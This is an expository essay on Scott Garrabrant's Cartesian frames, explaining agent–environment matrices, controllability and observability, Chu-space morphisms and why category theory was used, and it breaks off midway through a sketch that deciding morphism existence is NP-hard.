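# Why category theory was chosen as the language for agent–environment splits

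## Agents, environments and Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical description of one way to divide the world into an agent, the part that chooses, and an environment, which is everything else. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, introduced the idea in October 2020. He developed it in the language of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. A single frame needs hardly any mathematics, since it can be read as a table with rows and columns. This raises the question of why he used such an abstract language and what it gave him that the tables alone did not.

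### The trouble with a fixed boundary

Most formal theories of rational choice start with an agent and a separate world. The agent has a list of actions, the world turns each action into an outcome, and a rational agent picks the action whose outcome scores highest. This assumes a function from actions to outcomes and a definite boundary between the agent and that function.

*Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) illustrates the agent–environment split with Alexei, a man playing a video game. He can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels because the game does not contain him. The full text, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that environment, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it.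 Her action is also a fact about the world, which makes it hard to say what "choosing the best action" means for her.

The difficulty arises even in trivial decisions. Suppose Emmy can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and has deduced from how she works that she will take the five. The usual way to value taking the ten is to calculate the probability of each outcome given that she takes it, which requires dividing by the probability that she takes it. That probability is now zero, so the calculation gives 0/0.

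AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, resembles Alexei. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy. The separation fails when one AIXI meets another, because AIXI considers only environments of a certain computable kind and is not itself of that kind. Each agent's environment is therefore outside the class it considers, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that theorems that assume the true environment is in that class no longer apply.

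A theorist who separates an agent from its environment has to decide where to draw the boundary. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, one of them might see its decision as controlling both bodies or only its own, depending on how it draws the line around "yourself". The boundary can also fall inside a single mind. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a part of itself to make money, and that part can then behave like an agent with its own goals. For some purposes we can treat a sports team as one agent, and for others we can treat the goalkeeper as the agent and the rest of the team as part of the environment. Standard game theory has no good way to represent agents that overlap like this, because it gives each player a separate piece of the world.

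### One function from two sets

Garrabrant (2020), in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, kept the split between agent and environment but demoted it from a feature of the world to a way of looking at the world. He starts from a set W of possible worlds. A possible world is usually a complete history at some level of detail, and W might have billions of elements or four. A Cartesian frame over W then consists of a set A of agent options, a set E of environment options, and a function

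A × E → W

that assigns to every pair (a, e) exactly one world, written a·e. When the sets are finite the whole thing fits in a matrix, with a row for each agent option, a column for each environment option, and a world in each cell. The same W can carry many different frames, and none of them counts as the true one.

The definition is deliberately sparse. An element of A is a way the agent can choose to be, such as a single act or a plan for an entire year. An element of E can stand for a state of the surroundings or for what the agent is unsure about. The frame contains no probabilities, preferences or representation of time, and no prediction of which row the agent will pick. It also omits inputs and outputs, which Garrabrant hoped to derive from the pattern of worlds in the matrix, so that the theory would depend less on questions such as whether a speaker's output is the movement of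 the mouth or the words.

The drawback of this sparseness is that a frame leaves part of Emmy's puzzle unanswered. *Cartesian Frames* (2021), the later paper on the theory, assumes that the agent has several actions open to it and is free to pick any of them, but the puzzle was partly about what such freedom could amount to for a piece of the physical world. A frame does let the theorist move the boundary between agent and environment.

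### The umbrella, with and without the weather

The standard example comes from *Cartesian Frames*, the slides of Garrabrant's October 2020 talk. A person decides whether to carry an umbrella, and it either rains or stays sunny. W has four worlds, one for each combination of umbrella and weather: ur, us, nr and ns. If the person must decide without knowing the weather, the frame is a 2×2 matrix.

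| | rain (r) | sun (s) |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella (u) | ur | us |
| no umbrella (n) | nr | ns |

If the person can see the sky before deciding, they gain two policies, carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains (u↔r) and carrying it exactly when it is sunny (u↔s). The environment's options stay the same, so the matrix is now 4×2.

| | rain (r) | sun (s) |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
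| u↔r | ur | ns |
| u↔s | nr | us |

The matrix is the same whether we treat u and n as the basic options and the other two as policies built from them, or start from "match the rain" and "match the sun" and build u and n from those as constant policies.

Garrabrant replaces outputs and inputs with properties of the world, which are subsets of W. A subset S is *ensurable* if some row lies entirely inside S, so that the agent can guarantee S whatever the environment does. It is *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside S, and *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable. In the 2×2 frame, the person can ensure {ur, us}, "I have an umbrella", by picking the top row, and can prevent it by picking the bottom row. The larger set {ur, us, nr} is also ensurable, since it contains the top row, but it is not controllable, because preventing it would require a row containing only ns.

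A subset S is *observable* if the agent can condition any choice on it. This means that for any two rows a₀ and a₁, the matrix must contain a row that agrees with a₀ wherever its own entry is in S and with a₁ wherever its own entry is outside S. If S is rain, {ur, nr}, and a₀ and a₁ are u and n, the required row has the entries ur under rain and ns under sun. The 4×2 frame contains this row, u↔r, and a suitable row for every other pair. The 2×2 frame lacks it, so the person in that frame cannot observe rain.

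| | 2×2 frame | 4×2 frame |
|---|---|---|
| Ensurable | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} and every larger set (7 in all) | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {us, nr} and every larger set (9 in all) |
| Controllable | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {us, nr} |
| Observable | the empty set and W | the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and W |

No set in the table is both controllable and observable in the same frame, and the same is true of any frame whose environment has at least one option. Suppose the person could observe "I have an umbrella", and tried to follow the rule "if I have one, do as in row n; if I have none, do as in row u". No entry in the rain column obeys this rule, because having the umbrella would require not having it, and vice versa. The same argument shows that, for any observable S, each column must lie wholly inside S or wholly outside it. A controllable S has one row inside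 it and another outside it, so every column contains both kinds of entry and S cannot be observable.

Extreme cases show how well the terms "control" and "observe" fit their formal definitions. If one agent chooses the weather as well as the umbrella, the matrix has four rows and one column. This agent controls every subset of W except the empty set and W itself, and observes only those two. If the agent instead has no choice at all, the matrix has one row and four columns, and the agent observes all sixteen subsets. This use of "observes" sounds odd, because the agent hasn't looked at anything. Garrabrant defends it on the grounds that "observing" here means having something to condition one's choices on, and an agent with only one option satisfies every such condition trivially.

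The oddity is sharper if the 4×2 frame gains a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the person is born and every row contains the same world, m. Every ensurable set must now contain m and every preventable set must exclude it, so no set is both, and the person controls nothing. The person still counts as observing the meteor, despite not existing in m, because all four rows agree in that column. Garrabrant addresses the loss of control with a further operation that assumes the meteor doesn't strike. The result about observing may be hard to accept, but it follows from the definition, which Garrabrant leaves unchanged.

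### Where categories come in

Two sets and one function are enough to define a Cartesian frame and to work out what its agent can ensure, control or observe. The need for category theory arises in describing how two frames are related, such as those of a person who sees the sky and a person who does not, or those of a team and its goalkeeper.

A category consists of objects and maps between them, also called morphisms or arrows. In the most familiar example, the objects are sets and the maps are functions. Maps must compose. For example, doubling a number and then adding three is the single function that sends x to 2x + 3. Composition must be associative, so in a chain of three maps it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair one combines first. Every object also needs an identity map, which changes nothing when composed with another map. For a set, this is the function that returns its input.

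The maps, or arrows, in a category need not be functions. For example, the whole numbers form a category with one arrow from m to n whenever m ≤ n. Composing the arrows for 2 ≤ 5 and 5 ≤ 9 gives the arrow for 2 ≤ 9, and the identity arrow on 5 is the arrow for 5 ≤ 5. Every category has an *opposite category*, with the same objects and all the arrows reversed. For the whole numbers, this replaces ≤ with ≥.

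A *functor* is a map from one category to another. It sends objects to objects and maps to maps, and it preserves composition and identities. Rounding down, for example, sends each real number to a whole number and preserves order, so 2.7 ≤ 3.1 becomes 2 ≤ 3.

To make frames into a category, one has to say what a map between two of them is. Let C be a frame with agent options A, environment options E and function ·, and let D be a frame over the same W with agent options B, environment options F and function ⋆. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

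a·h(f) = g(a)⋆f for every a in A and every f in F.

A morphism from C to D consists of two functions, one taking C's agent options to D's and the other taking D's environment options back to C's. For any agent option in C and environment option in D, translating the agent option into D must lead to the same world as translating the environment option into C.

For example, there is a morphism from the 2×2 umbrella frame to the 4×2 frame in which g sends u and n to the rows with the same names, and h maps rain and sun to themselves. The two sides of the equation give the same world in all four combinations. Garrabrant interprets a morphism as an interface through which one frame's agent can play another frame's game.

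Morphisms of this kind compose. Follow (g₀, h₀) from C to D by (g₁, h₁) from D to a third frame with environment options K and function ⋄. The new forward function applies g₀ and then g₁; the new backward function applies h₁ and then h₀. For any a in A and k in K, two uses of the condition give

a·h₀(h₁(k)) = g₀(a)⋆h₁(k) = g₁(g₀(a))⋄k,

so the composite is again a morphism. The identity morphism leaves both sets of options as they are. Garrabrant's *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (2020) goes through these checks and calls the resulting category Chu(W).

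Before the theory of Cartesian frames, mathematicians already called the same objects Chu spaces, without interpreting them in terms of agency. nLab's *Chu construction*, an entry in an online reference work on category theory, presents the category of Chu spaces as one product of a general method for building categories. Mathematicians usually study the case in which W has only two elements, but Garrabrant let W be any set of worlds.

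He also needed a way to say when two frames differ only in bookkeeping. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if deleting duplicate rows and duplicate columns leaves the same matrix in both, apart from the labels. Suppose the worlds record only whether the person ends up wet or dry, so that nr becomes "wet" and the other three worlds become "dry"; the 4×2 frame then looks like this:

| | rain | sun |
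|---|---|---|
| u | dry | dry |
| n | wet | dry |
| u↔r | dry | dry |
| u↔s | wet | dry |

The last two rows repeat the first two. Deleting them gives the same frame as applying the same relabelling to the 2×2 frame, so the two frames are now equivalent. Seeing the sky doesn't help someone who cares only about staying dry, since always carrying the umbrella already keeps them dry.

Garrabrant's *Biextensional Equivalence* (2020) gives a second definition of the same relation, using morphisms between the frames in both directions, and proves that the two definitions agree. He keeps both because deleting rows and columns is easier when one has the matrix, while the morphism definition is easier to use in categorical proofs.

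## The reasons the authors gave

Garrabrant wrote far more about why he wanted frames than about why he wanted a category of them. He made a full case for frames that doesn't depend on categories, but he does not seem to have published a dedicated defence of using category theory, and his remarks about the mathematics are scattered. He set out the theory in twelve posts between 22 October and 11 November 2020, and gave a talk on it while they were appearing. He looked back on it in an interview in June 2021. In September 2021 he wrote the later paper with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild, both of the Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science at the University of California, Irvine.

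### The case for frames

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* ends with a section called "Why Cartesian Frames?", where Garrabrant gives three reasons for writing the posts. First, he had a new perspective on his colleagues' work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and wanted to see whether the mathematical object and its philosophical interpretation would convey it. This perspective, rather than the mathematical structure itself, seemed important to him. Second, he wanted collaborators. Third, he hoped that a decent-sized group of people on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss AI safety, would come to use Cartesian frames as readily as they used the standard model of an agent.

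None of this favours one kind of mathematics over another. The hope for a community might count against category theory, since it gives newcomers more to learn. In *9* (2021), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, Garrabrant told Daniel Filan that he left category theory out of his next theory partly because of the extra prerequisites.

The slides of the 2020 talk *Cartesian Frames* list Marcus Hutter's agent model, Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory as the theory's three "conceptual parents", and don't include category theory among them.

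Garrabrant meant frames to replace Hutter's model, which he calls the cybernetic agent model. In that model, an agent and an environment interact over time through a fixed channel of actions and observations. Garrabrant thinks the model is often useful, but he wanted to treat it as an approximation with known limits. He hoped that looser versions of "action" and "observation" would work better in awkward cases, such as two agents who each try to decide by predicting what the other will do.

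The objects resemble those of game theory. A normal-form game is a matrix with a row for each strategy of one player, a column for each strategy of the other, and a pair of payoffs in each cell. A frame has worlds in the cells instead. If we replace each world with the payoffs the two sides would get in it, the frame becomes a normal-form game, although Garrabrant admits that giving the environment payoffs is a bit odd.

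Garrabrant took a way of reasoning from Pearl. Pearl starts with a joint probability distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values that some variables can take. He infers from its patterns which variables could have influenced which others, so time and causality are results of the analysis. Garrabrant wanted to do something similar for agents, and *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* compares his approach with Pearl's.

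| | What one starts from | What one works out |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | the probability of each combination of values | a diagram of causes and effects |
| Games | a matrix of strategies | the order of moves and what each player knows |
| Agency | a Cartesian frame | control, observation, subagents and time |

### Deriving time from a matrix

The middle row of the table best shows what "working out" means here. Game theorists can also write a game in extensive form, as a tree that shows who moves when and what they know at that point. Turning the tree into a matrix is routine. Garrabrant wanted to know how much of the tree one can recover from the matrix alone, with the labels removed.

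His example is the ultimatum game. Suppose that a proposer has 12 units to divide and offers the responder either 6 or 3. The responder hears the offer and then accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Let the worlds record the offer and the answer, so that 6a is the world in which the responder accepts an offer of 6 and 3r the world in which the responder rejects an offer of 3. With the responder as the agent, the frame is:

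| | offer 6 | offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| accept either | 6a | 3a |
| reject either | 6r | 3r |
| accept only 6 | 6a | 3r |
| accept only 3 | 6r | 3a |

We can tell from this matrix that the offer was available to the responder, without being told who moved first and even though frames are defined without reference to time or information. The matrix is the 4×2 umbrella frame with different names for the worlds, so {6a, 6r} is observable for the same reason that rain was. This means the responder can make the answer depend on the offer. If the responder had to answer before hearing the offer, only the top two rows would remain, and {6a, 6r} would no longer be observable.

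How much we can recover depends on how finely the worlds describe what happens. Suppose they record only the payoffs, which are (6, 6), (9, 3) or (0, 0). Both kinds of rejection are now the same world, so each column contains (0, 0) and one other world. Since an observable set can't split a column, any observable set that contains (0, 0) must contain every world, and any that doesn't must be empty. The responder now observes nothing of interest, although the rules of the game haven't changed. Garrabrant didn't regard this dependence as a defect, since one of his aims was to separate the features of agency that depend on how the world is described from those that don't.

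Garrabrant saw a more general hint of time in the result that an agent can't observe what it controls. Because the two never overlap, it is natural to think of what the agent observes as coming before what it controls. But this gives each frame only one "before" and one "after". If the options in a frame are plans for a whole year, the agent observes only what it can condition on at the start of the year. To represent an agent that learns during the year, Garrabrant needed a further construction, which he left to the last post.

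Unlike Pearl, whose method begins with a given list of variables, Garrabrant didn't want to assume that possible worlds come already divided into variables. He preferred to start from the worlds and derive the variables, or to allow several incompatible ways of dividing the same worlds. In a footnote he says he doubts there is a single true set of variables because of problems in which an agent simulates the predictor that is trying to foresee its choice, but he doesn't argue the point there.

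Garrabrant told Filan that he breaks an idea down one level when it is important and its pieces don't fit together, rather than reducing everything to its smallest parts. Decision theory seemed to him to need this, because its edge cases suggest that it rests on something improvised. He also said that a large part of the motivation for frames was to make time "more derived".

At least to begin with, the whole programme can be carried out with rows, columns and subsets. The ultimatum example needed nothing else. In the section where Garrabrant argues for frames, he mentions categories only in the list of contents, where he gives "the category of Chu spaces" as a topic for the next post.

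### The case made to philosophers

The 2021 paper, also called *Cartesian Frames*, is written for philosophers and gives different reasons. It emphasises levels of description and subagents rather than time and embedded agents.

The first of these topics goes back to a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised. Anyone making a decision has to simplify it, and so chooses within a "small world" that leaves out most of the detail. The best act in the small world may not be the best once the detail is put back. The paper doesn't solve this problem, but its authors expect that a precise way of moving between coarse and fine descriptions will help.

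The authors are interested in subagents because of a debate about groups, in which some philosophers hold that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and vice versa. One way to test this is to ask whether learning strategies that work for isolated individuals also work for the members of a group. That approach gives the group no actions of its own and counts it as rational if its members succeed. In the theory of frames, a group can be an agent with its own options, which may differ from those of its members. We could then apply a single standard, such as maximising expected utility, to the group and to each member.

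These reasons support using category theory more directly than the ones from 2020 do, because studying two descriptions of one decision, or a group and its members, requires more than one frame and some account of how the frames are related. They don't show that the account has to be categorical, and the paper doesn't claim that it has to be.

### Remarks about the mathematics

Garrabrant stated some of his reasons for particular choices involving category theory. He offered another only in hindsight, and we have to infer the rest from what he did.

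*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that it gives Chu spaces a new name because of its interpretation of them, which also draws attention to different mathematical questions. It doesn't specify these questions, but questions about what an agent can control or observe are an easy example. A subset of W is controllable exactly when its complement is, and the same goes for observability. So in the usual case, where W has two elements, there is only one interesting question about what an agent controls and one about what it observes, while with four elements there are seven of each.

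This is a stated reason for the name, but not for using categories, since one can study a Chu space as a plain matrix. But because frames are Chu spaces, Garrabrant could draw on existing results. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, he says that he will mostly present standard facts about Chu spaces, in that post and the next, and explain what they mean for agents. According to the 2021 paper, mathematicians mostly study Chu spaces from a categorical perspective. Someone who wants to use their results will therefore usually find them in that language. I think this is the most plausible explanation of how category theory entered the project, but I am inferring it from Garrabrant's practice, since he never states it.

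Garrabrant says he took many of his symbols from linear logic, a logic in which using a premise can use it up, because its operations turned out to have meaningful interpretations for agents. However, he writes the dual of C as C* instead of linear logic's usual C^⊥. In Chu(W), ⊥ is the name of a particular frame, and a superscript normally indicates maps out of whatever it names, so a reader would take C^⊥ to be built from the maps from ⊥ to C. The dual actually corresponds to the maps from C to ⊥.

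The symmetry of agent and environment first comes up in connection with games, where neither player has a special status. Swapping agent and environment transposes the matrix and gives another frame, the dual. The slides restate this as the fact that Chu(W) has the same structure as its opposite category, and say that this "illustrates the symmetry". The remark is explicit, but it is a weak reason for using categories, because the symmetry is already visible from transposing the matrix.

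The 2021 paper comes closest to stating an argument. The authors list being able to define morphisms among the novel strengths of frames, and say that morphisms are useful because they relate one frame to another and can be used to define further concepts. But they explain the theory mainly through matrices, which they think decision theorists know better, and leave most of the categorical detail to an appendix. There they say that the categorical constructions "may offer powerful insights" and that they hope to rewrite the theory in purely categorical terms. In the conclusion, they list a categorical foundation as future work, partly to find out how much it would simplify proofs. So almost a year after the first posts, they still regarded the value of a fully categorical version as an open question.

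Another reason seems to be that Garrabrant valued defining the same concept in several ways, as he had with biextensional equivalence. The second part of his talk was to include a categorical redefinition of what an agent controls and observes, and a later post gives eight definitions of observability.

He came close to saying so in hindsight, when he told Filan about his definitions of a subagent. One of them, which uses morphisms, was very short but "kind of opaque". Its agreement with another definition showed that it captured something people care about, and its simplicity suggested to him that it was "carving it at the joints". This is his strongest endorsement of a categorical definition, though it concerns only one concept. The definition is also short only if morphisms, composition and the frame ⊥ are already defined, so the appeal to simplicity is open to question.

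### The Topos Institute summit

A broader argument for category theory in AI safety comes from a summit that the Topos Institute held online over three weeks in May 2021. David Spivak, Andrew Critch and Garrabrant organised it to bring together category theorists and AI safety researchers. Joseph Hirsh, a category theorist who attended as recorder, wrote the summit's report with help from others.

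Hirsh writes in *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* that AI safety depends on ideas such as agency, intelligence and control, for which nobody yet has good mathematical abstractions. Category theory seems well suited to these ideas, Hirsh concludes, because it has a record of making sense of complicated structures that numbers and other simple measures describe badly. It also emphasises "context over content", studying things through their relations to other things.

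Hirsh's account of the summit can't explain why Garrabrant chose category theory for frames, because the summit took place six months after he had finished the posts. The account also hardly mentions frames. They appear in the title of a lecture by Stuart Armstrong, but Hirsh's summary of it discusses only Armstrong's own "generalised models". Valeria de Paiva spoke about Chu objects as a way to represent problems and their answers, which is a different interpretation of closely related mathematics. Garrabrant lectured on factored sets.

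Hirsh reports that when a safety researcher spoke of controlling AI, a category theorist might ask whether the thermostat controls the room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. He sympathised with such questions, but in most of the conversations he witnessed he heard no explicit attempt to move on from them to usable tools. He suggested another summit to test whether any of the proposed abstractions were good for the job.

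One of his suggestions does apply to frames. He observes that mathematicians have often dealt with a paradox by replacing a universal assumption with some structure. After Russell's paradox, for example, they stopped assuming that every description defines a set and specified which ways of building sets are allowed. Garrabrant similarly stopped assuming a single boundary between agent and environment and made the boundary part of each frame. But a single matrix is enough to do that without categories.

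## Comparing agents by maps that preserve outcomes

The simplest way to compare two agents is to list the sets of worlds that each can ensure and see whether one list contains the other. Comparing them by morphisms is stricter and keeps some information that the lists lose.

### Why one function runs backward

A morphism sends agent options forward but environment options back. It is natural to ask what would go wrong if both functions ran forward.

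Suppose C describes a person who knows that it will rain, so its matrix has only a rain column, with the entries ur and nr. Let D be the 2×2 umbrella frame. With two forward functions, we could send u and n to the rows with the same names and rain to rain, and the outcomes would agree. But the person in C can ensure {ur} by taking the umbrella, and the person in D can't, because it may be sunny. The forward functions miss this difference because they don't involve D's sun column. A backward function must map every environment option in D, including sun, to one in C. The worlds us and ns don't appear in C, so there is no morphism from C to D. There is a morphism from D to C, because its backward function only has to map rain to rain.

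We can also derive the backward direction from the forward one. An environment option in D assigns a world to each of D's agent options. Translating C's agent options into D's therefore gives each of them a world too. The morphism condition requires this assignment to be one of C's columns. *Chu are you*, an informal introduction to Chu spaces, compares the forward map to a question about whether a proposed translation is allowed, and the backward map to an answer that gives a column of C for every column of D. If C has no duplicate columns, each column of D has at most one match in C, so the forward map determines the backward one.

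Continuous functions follow this pattern. Each topological space comes with a chosen family of subsets, its open sets. A function is continuous if, for every open set in the target, the points that land in it form an open set in the source. A continuous function therefore takes points forward to the target and open sets back to the source. Parente (2024), in *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms*, explains that if we treat topological spaces as Chu spaces, with points as rows and open sets as columns, the morphisms between them are exactly the continuous functions.

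### Playing another agent's game

The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* illustrates morphisms with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. Each world is a number for how much she likes the result. The highway is always worth 5 because it gets her there on time. The seaside road is worth 7 in sunshine, 5 under cloud, which hides the view, and 1 in rain, which also makes her late. She then discovers a country road, worth 6 in any weather because it is as fast as the highway and always has a nice view.

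| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let C be the frame with only the first two rows and D the frame with all three. There is a morphism from C to D that sends each road and each kind of weather to its namesake. There is no morphism from D to C, because the country road would have to map to a row of 6s and C contains no 6.

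In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant gives two interpretations of a morphism from C to D, one of which treats it as an interface. This interface can be written as a frame whose rows are C's agent options and whose columns are D's environment options. Each cell contains the world on which the two sides of the morphism condition agree. Garrabrant describes C's agent as playing D's game while still thinking it is playing its own.

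This description fits the only other morphism from C to D better than it fits the one above, where the two games look alike. The other morphism sends both of C's roads to the highway and all three kinds of weather to cloud. If the driver in C picks the seaside road, the interface puts her on D's highway, where she gets 5 whatever the weather. The seaside road would also have given her 5 under cloud, so as far as she can tell from the outcome, she took the seaside road on a cloudy day. Her highway option also gives 5 on both sides, so the condition holds in all six cases. A morphism can therefore preserve outcomes while discarding much of what made a choice interesting, in this case the chance of a 1 or a 7.

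### At least as strong

On Garrabrant's other reading, a morphism from C to D means that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. This is easiest to see when neither function sends two options to the same option. D's agent then has a counterpart for each of C's agent's options, and perhaps extra options, while D's environment has no more options than C's. Garrabrant compares the morphism to instructions for stealing strategies, because D's agent can copy any option a by playing g(a).

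It follows that D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. The proof takes two lines.

Suppose C's agent can ensure S, so that some row a has a·e in S for every e in E.

Then g(a)⋆f = a·h(f) is in S for every f in F, so D's agent can ensure S by choosing g(a).

The same argument works for preventable sets if "in S" is replaced with "outside S", and the two arguments together cover controllable sets. In the driver's case, C's agent can ensure exactly the sets that contain 5. The seaside road adds no other sets, because its row also contains a 5. D's agent can ensure every set that contains 5 or 6, including {6, 7}, which means it can guarantee a result of at least 6.

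A stronger agent in this sense isn't necessarily better off. Garrabrant points out that the environment options missing from D may have been good for the agent, so being stronger implies being better off only in a zero-sum game, where whatever helps one side hurts the other. For example, a person who knows it will rain counts as at least as strong as a person who might get sunshine, even if both would prefer sun.

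### What a list of powers leaves out

Garrabrant says that the existence of a morphism tells us more than that one agent can ensure more than another. He doesn't give an example of the difference, but a small one is easy to construct and check by hand. It isn't a published result. Let W be {0, 1, 2}, and compare these frames:

| C | e₀ | e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0 | 1 |
| a₁ | 0 | 2 |

| D | f₀ | f₁ |
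|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 0 | 1 |
| b₁ | 2 | 0 |

In each frame, one row contains 0 and 1 and the other contains 0 and 2. Each agent can therefore ensure only {0, 1}, {0, 2} and W, but there is no morphism between the frames in either direction.

There is no map from D to C because C's column e₀ contains only 0s. Whichever rows a map sent b₀ and b₁ to, D would need a column in which both b₀ and b₁ lead to 0, and it has none.

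From C to D, there are four ways to translate the agent's options:

- If a₀ and a₁ both go to the same row of D, every entry in that row must match a column of C whose two entries are equal. The only such column contains 0s, and neither row of D consists only of 0s.
- If a₀ goes to b₀ and a₁ to b₁, then f₁ requires a column of C with 1 above 0, which doesn't exist.
- If a₀ goes to b₁ and a₁ to b₀, then f₀ requires a column with 2 above 0, which doesn't exist either.

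The frames differ in which outcomes share a column. In C, both 0s are in the same column, so the agent's choice makes no difference under e₀ and decides between 1 and 2 under e₁. In D, the choice matters in both columns. A list of ensurable sets doesn't capture this difference because each row is considered separately, whereas a morphism has to match whole columns.

Also listing what each agent can observe separates these two frames, because C's agent can observe {0} and D's agent can observe only the empty set and W. But this doesn't work in general. If we add a third column to C, with 0 above 2, C's agent can no longer observe {0}. The frames then agree on every ensurable, controllable and observable set, but the arguments above still rule out a morphism in either direction.

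*Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* (van Benthem, 2000) gives a more general account of what morphisms preserve. It treats Chu spaces with two values as structures that logical formulas can describe, and identifies the formulas that stay true when we follow a morphism, which van Benthem calls *flow formulas*. For agents, these are statements built from facts about single cells using "and", "or", "there is an agent option" and "for every environment option", but not "for every agent option" or "there is an environment option". As Parente explains, a first-order statement stays true under every morphism if and only if it is logically equivalent to a flow formula.

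"The agent can ensure S" has this form, since it means that there is an agent option such that, for every environment option, the result is in S. To fit it into the two-valued theory, we only need to replace each world with a record of whether it is in S.

Morphisms don't in general preserve observability, because its definition begins with "for any two agent options". Suppose a person has committed to carrying an umbrella, so that their frame has the single row ur, us. With only one option, they trivially observe rain. There is a morphism from this frame to the 2×2 umbrella frame, so the agent in the 2×2 frame counts as at least as strong. That agent has one more option, but it can't observe rain. A morphism from C to D does preserve observability if every option of D's agent is the image of some option of C's agent. Given any two rows of D, we can then choose rows of C that map to them,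 find the row of C that combines those two, and map it to D.

Fields and Glazebrook (2018), in *A mosaic of Chu spaces and Channel Theory*, report another of van Benthem's results: for finite two-valued Chu spaces, a morphism from C to D exists exactly when every flow formula that is true in C is also true in D. The same comparison can therefore be made without categories, by listing all the flow formulas. This reduces the advantage of morphisms over lists, although a morphism replaces the whole list with two functions. A statement of the same kind separates our two three-valued frames. "There are two agent options that, in every environment, either both lead to 0 or lead to 1 and 2 respectively" is true of C and false of D.

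### Two kinds of strength

An agent can become stronger by gaining options or by facing fewer obstacles. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates both with a student who has a test the next day. If she ignores the test, she gets a C+. If she studies, her grade depends on whether she oversleeps and whether her teacher is unusually demanding. A day earlier, she could also have arranged to copy another student's answers for a guaranteed A+, but she decided against it, so her earlier frame has one more row than her present one. If she learned that the teacher is demanding, her frame would have one fewer column.

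There is a morphism from the student's present frame to each of the other two, but none between those two. The student who could cheat can ensure an A+, which the student who knows about the teacher can't. In the other direction, the better-informed student can study without having to allow for a typical teacher, and no row in the frame with cheating gives only the outcomes she still faces. Garrabrant concludes that their options are too different for a direct comparison of strength.

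So far the two kinds of strength have not conflicted. Garrabrant's handshake example shows that they can. In the following frame the result is w₀ by default, and it is w₁ only if the agent and the environment both cooperate:

| | e₀ | e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | w₀ | w₀ |
| a₁ | w₀ | w₁ |

This frame can be compared with a smaller one whose only cell is w₀. There is a morphism from the larger frame to the smaller that sends both agent options to the only one available and the single environment option back to e₀. There is also one in the other direction, which sends the single agent option to a₀ and both environment options back to the only one available. Each agent should therefore be at least as strong as the other. But only the larger frame contains w₁, and the two are not biextensionally equivalent, because they differ in size and neither has duplicate rows or columns.

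Garrabrant explains that his phrase "at least as strong" conflates two ideas. We can get the smaller frame from the larger by adding a promise from the environment to choose e₀, which leaves the agent with fewer obstacles, or by adding a commitment from the agent to choose a₀, which leaves it with fewer options. The smaller frame's agent is therefore stronger in one way and weaker in the other. This difference doesn't show up in any flow formula, because expressing "w₁ is possible" requires the phrase "there is an environment option".

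The driver's first frame has the same feature, although the 2021 paper doesn't mention it. The highway gives a row of 5s and cloud gives a column of 5s, so there are morphisms both ways between this frame and the single cell 5. Any frame with both a constant row and a constant column has morphisms to and from a single cell. We therefore can't distinguish a driver who might enjoy a sunny seaside road from someone with no choice who always gets 5 by checking only whether morphisms exist, or by comparing their ensurable sets.

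This counts against treating the existence of a morphism as a measure of strength, but the morphisms contain enough detail to separate the two ideas. As Garrabrant notes, every morphism from C to D is a composite of two others, one from C to the interface frame described earlier and one from that frame to D. The first changes only the environment's options, and the second changes only the agent's. In the handshake case, the promise accounts for the morphism to the single cell and the extra option for the morphism back.

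*Cartesian Frames* gives the two simplest changes separate names. An agent *commits* when we delete some of its rows, and we *assume* something about the environment when we delete some of its columns. The theory distinguishes a subagent from a merely weaker agent by how morphisms compose, not only by whether one exists.

### The difficulty of finding a morphism

According to Garrabrant, two large frames chosen at random will usually have no morphism between them. For example, suppose C and D are random 10×10 frames in which each entry is equally likely to be either of two worlds. A morphism from C to D must match every column of D with a column of C. A column of ten entries can have 1,024 patterns, so any particular pattern has less than a 1% chance of appearing among C's ten columns.

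Garrabrant knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists, and he conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete. We can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody has found a fast method for solving any problem of this kind. Such a method would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions we can check quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

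The conjecture seems to have no published answer, but a short argument shows that it is correct, at least when the number of worlds can grow with the size of the frames. Checking a proposed morphism is quick, since we only have to compare two worlds for each pair of an agent option in C and an environment option in D. To show that finding one is hard, we can turn a known NP-complete problem into a question about frames. The problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that linked points have different colours.

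Let the worlds be the names of the points, the three colours, and a blank. Then build the frames as follows:

- C's agent has one option for each point. One column gives each point's name. For each link, C also has six columns, one for each way of giving different colours to the two linked points. All other points get a blank.
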